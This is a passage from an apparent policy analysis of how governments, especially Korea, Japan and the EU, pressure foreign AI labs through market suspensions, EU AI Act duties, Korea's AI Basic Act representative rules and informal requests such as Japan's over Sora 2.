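| Twitch in Korea | Pay high network fees | Two local services | Left |

The burden of complying explains these results better than market size does. Canada is a much richer advertising market than Malaysia, yet Meta refused Canada's demand while xAI met Malaysia's. All the companies that came back after a suspension had made changes that their engineers and lawyers could finish in weeks, while Canada's demand and Korea's network rules required payments year after year.

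A company can also drop or withhold part of its service and keep selling the rest, as Meta did with news and Apple did with certain features. An AI lab can likewise keep an older model on sale in a country and withhold its newest one. A government that threatens to close its whole market may therefore find that the lab has already withdrawn just the disputed product, which costs the lab far less than leaving but still hurts the country's users.

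Public anger helped in the Grok case, because no company wants to defend sexual images of children and no other government was likely to take the developer's side. Such anger was not essential in Italy, where OpenAI complied with the Garante's decision in 2023 even though some of the anger was directed at the Garante and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate.

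In the successful cases, the companies' home governments mostly stayed out of the dispute or put pressure on the company too. California was investigating Grok while Indonesia was blocking it. After Korea suspended DeepSeek's downloads, China's foreign ministry said it expected Chinese firms to obey local law and hoped other countries would not politicise the matter. By contrast, American trade officials complained about Canada's news law before it passed. With so few cases, this pattern may be a coincidence, but a lab that expects support from the American government has less reason to give in.

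Nearly all these disputes were about privacy, content or payments. None of the suspensions forced a company to change how it trains a frontier model, apart from what personal data it may use. Ireland's data protection regulator has gone furthest in that direction. It took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from European users between May and August. Losing some of its data does a lab little harm. No government has yet closed its market to make a lab run a safety test, remove a dangerous capability or delay a model for months, so the quick successes in Rome and Seoul are weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

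### Leaks, and harm to local users

A common objection to blocks is that people get around them. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user in Jakarta appear to be in another country, and resellers can pass on access bought elsewhere. Chinese developers have used both routes for years to reach American models that the labs do not sell in China. Users in Malaysia could still reach Grok in January 2026 with a VPN or a change in their network settings. DeepSeek's main models are even harder to block because they are open-weight. The Garante could restrict DeepSeek's own service, but other companies were soon running copies of the model on their own servers.

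How much a leak matters depends on what the government wants. The Garante was worried about Italians' data going to China, and a copy of the model on a European server sends no data there. A leaky block can also be enough to put pressure on a lab. Samsung would not run its software teams through a VPN in breach of a Korean order, and customers like Samsung supply most of Anthropic's revenue. A student who gets through with a VPN does little to replace that revenue. But a leaky block fails if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, because they are the people most willing to get around it.

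Good evidence supports the complaint that blocks hurt local users first. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block and then recovered, partly because people got around the block. Searches for workarounds and use of the anonymity network Tor rose at the same time. A similar block would do more harm now that companies use AI agents for whole tasks instead of asking a chatbot for snippets of code.

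Alternatives reduce the harm of losing a service, though by less than a list of apps suggests. About 91% of Koreans who use the ChatGPT app also use Naver's (정, 2026, *韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용*), but they go to Naver for shopping, reviews and recent news, and an industry source described the two as complements. Claude, a closer substitute, had about 2.1 million app users in Korea in October, fifteen times as many as a year earlier (최, 2026, *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*). The number of people using SK Telecom's assistant, a domestic rival, fell by 42.5% over the same period. If Korea suspended ChatGPT, most of its users would probably switch to another American lab's assistant.

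Korea's handling of DeepSeek suggests a way to limit the damage. The Commission stopped only new downloads, which cut off DeepSeek's growth but left existing users alone. The same method would put more pressure on OpenAI, which added about 770,000 Korean app users in October, than on a lab whose market had stopped growing. A regulator could also forbid new business contracts but let existing ones continue. Such measures take longer to hurt the lab, but a government can keep them in place for months without its own programmers and companies demanding that it stop.

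## Whether one country's rule changes the model everywhere

When X restricted Grok in January 2026, it blocked some images only in places where they were illegal. OpenAI's 2023 form for keeping data out of training was available only to Europeans. Local changes like these can satisfy a privacy regulator, but they do little for a state worried about weapons or cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the version of the model sold elsewhere. Such a state needs the developer to change the model for everyone.

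### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

Companies sometimes follow one large market's rules in every country because that is cheaper than keeping several versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that it lets the EU set worldwide standards without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In the de facto form, firms change their products everywhere but other countries' laws stay the same. In the de jure form, other legislatures copy the rule, often because exporters that have already adapted want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost.

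A shorter version of the argument, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out five conditions. One is that the market is large relative to the firm's sales elsewhere. American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, barely reacted to its directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adapted. The EU has about 15% of ChatGPT's users worldwide and Korea about 2%, so the EU probably meets this condition and Korea alone probably does not.

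The state also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff and the power to shut out firms that disobey. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions in their sample have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can act on the results. It can test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. The Office has too few staff for this work, so developers may take the lead in implementing its rules.

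A country's rules must be the strictest to change the model everywhere, because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. If two governments are each strict on a different point, a firm may have to satisfy both and do more than either requires. This could happen in AI, since California and the EU have different definitions of the harms that developers must report.

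The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move. A tax on financial transactions drives trading abroad, but European consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules on food or chatbots. Bradford expects firms to adapt because they rarely give up such a market. AI labs, however, can hold back a single model without leaving the market.

The final condition is that the firm cannot easily treat countries differently. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. The EU stopped General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge on only one continent. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when pollen from genetically modified crops drifts into fields of crops meant for Europe. Often it is expensive to run two production lines, which is why Dow made all its chemicals comply with EU rules. By contrast, film distributors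 can sell DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can give its European workers longer holidays than its American ones. In such cases the EU can enforce its rules within its own market, but firms do not have to follow them elsewhere.

A requirement is divisible if an AI lab can meet it in one country without changing what it does elsewhere. A lab that complies can either keep a separate version for that country or apply the country's rule everywhere. It will choose the cheaper option, so the rule spreads only when the yearly cost of applying it everywhere else, including sales lost to less restricted rivals, is lower than the yearly cost of keeping a separate version.

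Suppose a lab makes $200 million a year in profit from a country's market and sees a 50% chance that the state will shut it out for not complying. The lab will pay up to $100 million to comply, since that is its expected loss from refusing. If making the model refuse more requests would cost $400 million worldwide but $20 million in a local version, the lab will build the local version. If a local version is impossible, it will not comply and will risk losing the market. A market worth $1.5 billion, about 40% of the estimated value of ChatGPT subscriptions in the EU, raises the limit to $750 million. The lab would then make the $400 million change worldwide, but only if it could not build a cheap local version. Being able to build one cheaply makes a lab more likely to obey a small state but less likely to change the model elsewhere.

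### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were the first to fully apply this theory to AI, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the law to produce both forms of the effect. Their main candidates were "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, a category they estimated at 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. They expected the rules to spread less for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional.

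Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea for frontier models is "early forking". If a rule affects a basic feature that developers fix early, a company that wants a non-compliant version has to split the project at that point and maintain two sets of technology. The split is cheap if the rule affects something that developers add at the end. The draft EU AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought that legislators might add some, and that developers might make these models meet EU requirements by default so that customers could build compliant products on them. Alex Engler was more sceptical that year, predicting a limited Brussels effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

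Legislators did add duties for general-purpose models before they passed the EU AI Act in 2024. The forecast about high-risk systems is still hard to check because the EU has postponed those rules, and companies have little reason to redesign products worldwide before the rules apply in Europe. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 to move the main deadline to December 2027, and to August 2028 for products already under EU safety laws. Negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the deadlines in May 2026, according to the FII Institute (2026).

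Few countries have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception and lists only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues count comprehensive bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of them enacted by July 2026. Korea has passed its own statute and is the only jurisdiction in their sample, besides the EU, that ties duties to a model's properties. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) suggests that the Act's influence abroad is less a Brussels effect than "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different versions of a policy and learn from the results.

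Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not adopt stricter rules than the EU. They were right about federal policy, but American policy has still affected Europe. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act as President Trump's administration pushed for light regulation. The leaders' fear of falling behind a less regulated competitor fits the old idea of a race to the bottom better than it fits Bradford's theory.

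### The EU's duties on frontier models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training computation, though a developer can try to rebut this. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the basic documentation, but interface, a European think tank, notes that the exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk.

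A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, tests each model before release and sends the AI Office a report on it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the company must also publish summaries of the framework and the reports and bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the main benefit is that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty.

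OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's AI code of practice by August 2025 and Google had promised to, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

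The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, its fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warned in September that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear.

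### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that the AI Act will spread as Europe's privacy law did, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his essay *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026). To comply with that law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data. After that, running a weaker system for other countries made no economic sense. An AI lab, by contrast, can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. This adds little cost because the model is the expensive part.

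The contrast with privacy law is overstated. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America away from its Irish company, so those users lost a legal route to the new European rights. Bradford had already pointed out that a strict rule gives a firm reason to develop technology that lets it treat countries separately.

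Christoph is more convincing when he says that the model can stay the same, since a lab can write a report for Brussels without changing the model's parameters. But some of these reports must describe tests, and a test of the model sold in Europe is also a test of the identical model sold in Texas. If the test shows that the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the lab's managers know that this is true in both places. They may still add safeguards only in Europe, but that decision would be awkward to defend after an attack elsewhere.

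Whether labs will keep two sets of documents depends partly on regulators. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that can prepare its evidence for Europe alone or in a form that other governments can use. The team may have to write five different packages if every regulator has its own template, but a single package may be cheaper if the AI Office sets a clear common format. Other countries could then receive the same documents even if the model stays the same.

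By contrast, according to Schwab and colleagues, M. V. Iradukunda argues in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025) that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide. Iradukunda's reasons are that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

The weak point is the assumption that a rule that applies to the model will also change it. The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which do change the model. They also include filtering inputs and outputs and limiting who gets access, which a developer does on its servers and can set differently for each country. A developer could therefore follow the Code closely in Europe without changing the model's parameters.

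The cost of customising also varies more than Iradukunda allows. Training a second frontier model from scratch for Europe would be extremely expensive. Fine-tuning a copy so that it refuses more requests costs far less, although the lab then has to test and maintain another version. The early-forking distinction applies here too, because a lab can add a filter after training but has to decide before training what data to leave out.

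Protecting the model against theft is the clearest case in Iradukunda's favour. A lab gains nothing by guarding the copy on a server in Frankfurt if a thief can take the same file from a server in Virginia. A European security requirement therefore protects Europe only if it covers every place where the lab keeps the model.

Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph himself makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the models, and the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specifies the requirements early enough. He and Iradukunda differ here mainly about how much the Code already demands. Christoph seems closer to the truth for most of its measures, because a lab can meet them with documents, tests and filters.

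### Seven demands, from cheap to costly

The table ranks the demands a deployer state might make of a lab, starting with the one that is probably cheapest. The last column gives the closest duty under EU law or the law of California, where most American frontier labs are based. A lab that already performs a duty can usually repeat it for another government at little cost.

| Demand | Can the lab limit it to one country? | Existing duty |
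|---|---|---|
| Name a local contact | Yes | EU, for developers based elsewhere |
| Label AI output | Mostly | EU and California |
| Publish a safety policy | No, anyone can read it | California; a summary under the EU Code |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | EU and California |
| Admit outside testers before release | The launch date, but not the findings | EU Code, with exceptions |
| Change what the model refuses | Usually, with filters | EU, where needed to reduce serious risks |
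| Change how the lab trains the model | Hardly ever | EU copyright rules, in part |

Appointing a local contact costs a salary or a law firm's fee and does not change the model. Labelling AI output takes some engineering. A lab can show a visible notice only to users in one country, but it may prefer to put a hidden watermark in everything it generates. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that labels would spread because removing the labels elsewhere could look dishonest. China also requires labels, so developers in both home states have reason to build the tools anyway.

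California's law already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so another country's demand for a published policy matters mainly for companies or subjects that the law doesn't cover. AI Frontiers notes that some companies had not yet published a safety framework when the EU wrote its Code.

Incident reports are different because much of their content is confidential. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but that does not give South Korea or Singapore a copy. The EU Code sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. A ministry outside the EU that receives a copy of that report learns something it could not have found online. Of the easy demands, asking for a copy probably gives a deployer state the most for its effort.

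Testing a model before release takes staff time and may delay the launch. The EU Code calls for independent evaluators, though a developer can go without them in some cases, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. California only requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Britain, Japan and Canada test models themselves with the developers' agreement, according to Schwab and colleagues. One careful test can inform every government, since the model is the same. But if twenty governments each insist on their own test, a developer may launch first in the least demanding countries and later in the others.

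A lab can change what its model refuses at little cost if it can filter requests by country. Such a filter can enforce a local ban on a type of image, but it would not stop a foreign attacker who uses an unfiltered version. A state worried about cyberattacks therefore needs the change everywhere, which raises the lab's cost from D to N. Filters on the developer's servers also do not work for open-weight models. Safeguards for these models have to be built in before release, and users may still be able to remove them.

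Of the demands a state can make, a change to training is the hardest for a developer to confine to one country and the hardest for a small state to win. California leaves training methods largely to the developer. The EU goes further on copyright: under its AI Act, developers who sell in Europe are expected to respect publishers' opt-outs wherever they train. A lab that leaves a newspaper out of its training data to comply also leaves it out for users in Tokyo, unless it trains a second model. This may be partly why xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and rejected the copyright chapter, though having to pay for data or lose it is enough to explain the refusal by itself.

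### Leicht's objection, and the replies

Leicht agrees with Iradukunda that strict conditions of sale can in effect regulate how a lab develops AI, because he thinks it is infeasible to develop wholly separate products for a vital market. He also considers the Code's safety chapter an effective way to implement the Act. His political objection is that such rules worked only while few politicians were paying attention.

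In Leicht's account, the GDPR succeeded because officials negotiated the details at a technical level and companies slowly built their procedures around the law. By the time serious opposition formed, the law was hard to undo. Each later attempt at such a law meets resistance sooner and has less time to become established. Governments now treat AI as a strategic matter and hesitate to leave it to foreign regulators. The American government also watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies, and European governments have to fear retaliation. Leicht does not expect a Democratic president to change this.

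He adds that these attempts do harm. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss a safety rule as a European import, and public talk of using foreign laws to constrain the United States has hardened resistance to international agreements. A middle power also uses up its limited influence in Washington on a benefit for the whole world instead of on its own defences or economy.

The history of the GDPR only partly fits Leicht's argument. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, American companies lobbied heavily, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance put privacy on front pages across Europe. The law passed and spread anyway, but the American government did not treat it the way it now treats European technology rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* also dates the American backlash to the years after the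 GDPR. Leicht's argument is therefore stronger if it is about the American government's attention than about public attention in general.

Christoph offers a way to gain influence without a confrontation. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating the model version tested, the evaluators' access and methods, and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide, without repeating the test, whether it was good enough. The format would save labs work, so they would have a reason to use it everywhere, and the American government would have little reason to object. This answers Leicht's objection for reports and tests, but not for demands that burden a lab more than they help it, which is where he expects the EU to give way.

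Schwab and colleagues offer a different, partial answer. Most of the states they studied already do what Leicht recommends and mainly regulate the use of AI, so his criticism applies mostly to the EU and, to a lesser degree, Korea. It gives Japan or Singapore little reason to abandon their approach, though it is a reason not to copy the EU's more ambitious duties.

The EU's record supports both sides. It has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Leicht's argument would predict. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, and most of the leading American labs have signed the Code. Most of those labs had already published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their signatures are weak evidence that Europe can make them do something burdensome. An order to withdraw or retrain a model would be a much harder test of Europe's influence.

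California's law gives deployer states some protection against Leicht's objection, because it is harder for the US government to call a demand foreign interference when an American state already makes the same one. That protection would disappear if Congress overrode the state's law, but the foreign demand would become more valuable because it might be the only legal duty of its kind left.

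## Legal orders and informal requests in Korea, Japan and Singapore

A government can impose a legal duty on a foreign lab and penalize noncompliance, impose a legal duty without a penalty, or make an informal request through guidelines, a letter or a meeting. Korea has a statute with fines, Japan has one without fines, and Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks. All three deal with the same few companies, so their results can be roughly compared to see what each method obtains.

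### Few provisions are binding

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in the 101 documents they mapped. About 84 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding instrument of their own. They include France and Germany, which get their binding rules from the EU, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa, which have none. Two of Korea's five instruments are binding, as are three of Singapore's thirteen. Japan has four soft-law instruments and one strategy.

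These counts measure how much governments have written, not how much they demand. A long guideline adds more provisions to the count than a short statute with a heavy fine. The study also covers only what the documents require and does not measure compliance.

The wording also doesn't show which documents companies will obey. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions with mandatory wording, most of them in documents that create no legally enforceable duty. Another 55 provisions are only recommendations but come from a body with enforcement powers. Financial regulators wrote many of these. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, so the guidance can take effect without a new law.

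Recommendations can also change behaviour outside finance. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's consumer agency had recommended more openness about AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. A Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the main frontier developers have not signed it. Chilean retailers deal with the consumer agency regularly, whereas a lab in San Francisco loses very little by ignoring a Canadian code.

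### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It also applies outside Korea, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a company with no office or server in Korea still falls under the Act if it offers its service there or earns money from Korean users.

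That authority is of little use to an official who has nobody to contact. Article 36 therefore requires large foreign AI companies to name a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea who deals with the ministry on the company's behalf. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
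- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

A company also needs a representative if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

The large American labs easily meet the test for total revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was more than six times the threshold. For smaller companies, the exchange rate can determine whether they are covered, because the ministry converts foreign revenue into won. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* puts 1 trillion won at $662 million, while the Korea Times put it at $751 million in November 2026. A company with revenue of $700 million would be covered at the first rate but not at the second.

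According to 이, the representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced models and asks the ministry whether a product counts as "high-impact". In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), that term covers AI with a serious effect on life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. The representative also supports the safety work for high-impact products and checks that the documents are accurate and current. If it breaks the law while doing any of this, the Act treats the violation as the company's own.

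The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000 to $22,500. This is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the total revenue threshold, and 0.3% of AI revenue for one that just meets the AI revenue threshold. The decree under the Act sets the fine for failing to name a representative at 20 million won, whether it is a company's first violation or its third.

이 considers the flat amount strict because there is no lighter penalty for a first offence. That may be true for a small firm, but a frontier lab would pay no more for a third refusal than for its first. The EU's maximum penalty rises with a company's worldwide turnover.

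The duties already apply, but the science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally neither investigate nor fine companies. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

### The safety duty, and whether it includes testing

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, assess and reduce risks over each model's life, run a system for managing those risks and submit the results to the ministry. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, points out that a model falls into this class only if it meets all three conditions: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and is capable of affecting fundamental rights broadly.

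A developer above Korea's threshold can still argue that its model fails one of the other two conditions, which are much harder to measure, whereas a developer above the EU's lower threshold has to rebut a presumption of systemic risk. But Korea's threshold matches California's, so the American labs already know which of their models are above it and could reuse much of their Californian paperwork in Korea.

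Schwab and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether Korea requires developers to test their models. In their abstract, they say that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Later they list two binding evaluation provisions that apply to model developers, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of the Korean statute.

The abstract is closer to the Korean text. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The article mainly lets the government support voluntary certification. It also requires companies that offer high-impact AI to try to get certified first, but a company can easily claim to have tried, and the Act has no fine for failing to try.

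Article 32, titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety", does, by contrast, impose a real duty. But the duty is to assess risks, and a developer could probably do much of that in a written analysis without letting anyone else test the model. Schwab and colleagues put such duties in a separate category, risk assessment, where Korea has five binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in their sample. None of the five names weapons of mass destruction or loss of control as a hazard to assess. The abstract is therefore right about model testing, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that Korea requires nothing of developers.

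The Act enforces the safety duty indirectly. It imposes fines for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to name a representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A lab that submitted no risk assessment would first receive an order, and would be fined at most 30 million won if it disobeyed.

The Act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found Korea's only such provision in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could threaten the wider system. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice that might partly fill this gap for developers above the compute threshold.

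### Three rules on local representatives

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the AI Basic Act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had both named a representative and registered it with the science ministry. ZDNet Korea reported that Google had filed its form and was correcting it, while OpenAI had not completed the process. This is the latest published count. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay and press them to register.

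Two other Korean laws make similar demands of some of the same companies, which allows a comparison.

| | AI Basic Act | Privacy law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Science ministry | Personal Information Protection Commission | Fair Trade Commission |
| How a company complies | Registers the representative and publishes its details | Names the representative in its privacy policy | Appoints a representative |
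| Key date | In force since 22 January 2026 | Changes due by 2 April 2026 | 21 January 2027 |
| Grace period | At least one year | Six months, now over | Three months |
| OpenAI | Not registered by August 2026 | Complied | Met the regulator in October 2026 |

Korea's privacy law already required foreign companies to name a representative. Since an amendment took effect in October 2025, a company with a Korean subsidiary must name that subsidiary. Before the change, the Commission found that AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had done so. Sixteen others, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had a Korean subsidiary but had named a law firm or another company. A law firm can pass on letters, but it may know little about the service and has no authority over the people who run it. The Commission recommended that all sixteen name their subsidiaries instead.

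OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline. Son, a DigitalToday reporter, later confirmed with the authorities that the company had made the appointment.

The consumer rule applies to online sellers and platforms. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that it covers companies with worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least one million Korean users a month. It also covers companies that have harmed consumers, or seem likely to, after breaking the e-commerce law and receiving an order to hand over information. The user threshold is much lower than the AI Basic Act's, which is one million users a day.

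The Fair Trade Commission has announced a three-month grace period, but an official told Lee that companies without a representative would be investigated immediately. On 28 October the Commission explained its guidelines to Alibaba, Temu and OpenAI and asked for their comments.

### Why OpenAI met one rule and delayed another

The amount of the fine cannot explain why companies were slow to register under the AI Basic Act. The privacy law's fine for failing to name a representative is also at most 20 million won, and OpenAI met that rule on time. Anthropic registered under the AI Basic Act while its fines were suspended.

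The regulators' other powers might explain why companies comply with informal requests. Korea's privacy commission can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue for serious violations, and in 2022 it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won. A company that expects to deal with the commission again has good reason to agree to a small request, such as a change to its privacy policy. The science ministry cannot impose a comparable fine under the AI Basic Act, but it matters to OpenAI as a partner, since the two signed a memorandum in October 2025 on AI in the public sector, training and data centres.

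The deadline could also explain OpenAI's behaviour. The guidance period under the privacy law ended on a set date, and the company acted the day before. The duty under the AI Basic Act began in January, but the ministry has promised only that fines will not start for "at least" a year, so a busy legal department will give that duty low priority.

The two laws also require different steps. Son explains that under the privacy law a company designates its own representative and publishes the name, and the regulator checks afterwards. The AI Basic Act requires a filing, which the ministry can send back, as it did with Google's. Google had evidently tried to comply, so it would be unfair to group it with companies that had done nothing.

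People in the industry gave ZDNet Korea another reason: the large foreign companies saw no urgency in naming an official contact because they had been talking to the ministry about the AI Basic Act since before it took effect. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because the privacy commission had also been in direct contact with OpenAI before the company complied. Private contact with the ministry also doesn't help Korean users who want to know whom to write to.

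Some companies may be waiting for the law to change. A bill introduced in May would give preference to Korean subsidiaries as representatives and require a permanent contact. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August to amend the AI Basic Act, including one that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

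A company that waits for the final text could wait for years. It would also gain little by waiting, since a company that changes its representative after registering only has to update its registration. Anthropic registered despite the same uncertainty.

The wording of Article 36 may be a bigger problem, because it applies to companies with no address or place of business in Korea, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have Korean subsidiaries. The International Trade Administration describes the rule as particularly relevant to American firms that serve Koreans from abroad without a local entity. The ministry reads it more broadly. An official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary. A lab could contest that reading, but OpenAI has said it will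 comply.

A ministry official told Son that the companies were still deciding how much authority a representative should have, because they worried more about the effects on their contracts and under international law than about a fine. A lab presumably does not want its sales office in Seoul to become legally responsible for a model built in California. If so, naming a representative is a bigger burden than the salary or legal fee alone, though still a far smaller one than changing a model.

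Anthropic named its Korean company as the representative and put a legal executive from its headquarters in charge of the role. This keeps control in California while giving the ministry a Korean address. The ZDNet reporter 이 wrote that Anthropic also promised a local team for sales, engineering, policy and operations when it opened its Seoul office in June. But Google and OpenAI had Korean staff too, so a local office does not explain why Anthropic was first.

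A fixed date and a regulator that can impose larger fines probably best explain OpenAI's choices. Three companies are too few to establish this, but January 2027 will provide a better test. The consumer rule takes effect on the 21st, and the first year of the AI Basic Act's grace period ends on the 22nd. If OpenAI appoints a representative under the consumer law on time but remains unregistered with the science ministry, the ministry's open-ended leniency will be hard to defend. If it does both, the delay in 2026 will look more like ordinary procrastination.

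### Japan's requests

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, does not provide for fines. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. When improper use of AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and then give the company guidance or advice. The Act gives it no power to order a change to a model or suspend a service. Officials have said they could publish the names of the worst offenders. Schwab and colleagues count no hard law in Japan, presumably because this statute imposes no enforceable duties on developers of general-purpose models.

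A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms take guidance to mean "obey", and gave the screening of telecommunications suppliers as the model case. The government issued guidance on national-security grounds that named no supplier, but everybody understood which one it meant. Telecommunications companies, however, depend for years at a time on the ministry that regulates them. OpenAI needs no Japanese licence to offer a chatbot, so foreign labs may not treat guidance the same way.

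The best-known test came with Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025. Users immediately made clips with characters from *Pokémon*, *One Piece* and other Japanese series. At first, copyright owners had to opt out with OpenAI if they did not want their characters used. On 10 October Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property and AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the government could use the AI Promotion Act if the problem continued.

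OpenAI did change Sora, which began to refuse many prompts that named famous characters. The company also promised copyright owners more control over whether and how their characters could appear, in a system closer to asking permission first. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the new controls on 3 October, a week before Kiuchi spoke. American film studios were also complaining, and they could sue OpenAI in the United States for very large sums.

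Altman singled out Japan's creative output in his announcement, so Japanese complaints may have had some effect. But OpenAI would probably have made the change without the Cabinet Office's request, which therefore added little by Dahl's measure of power.

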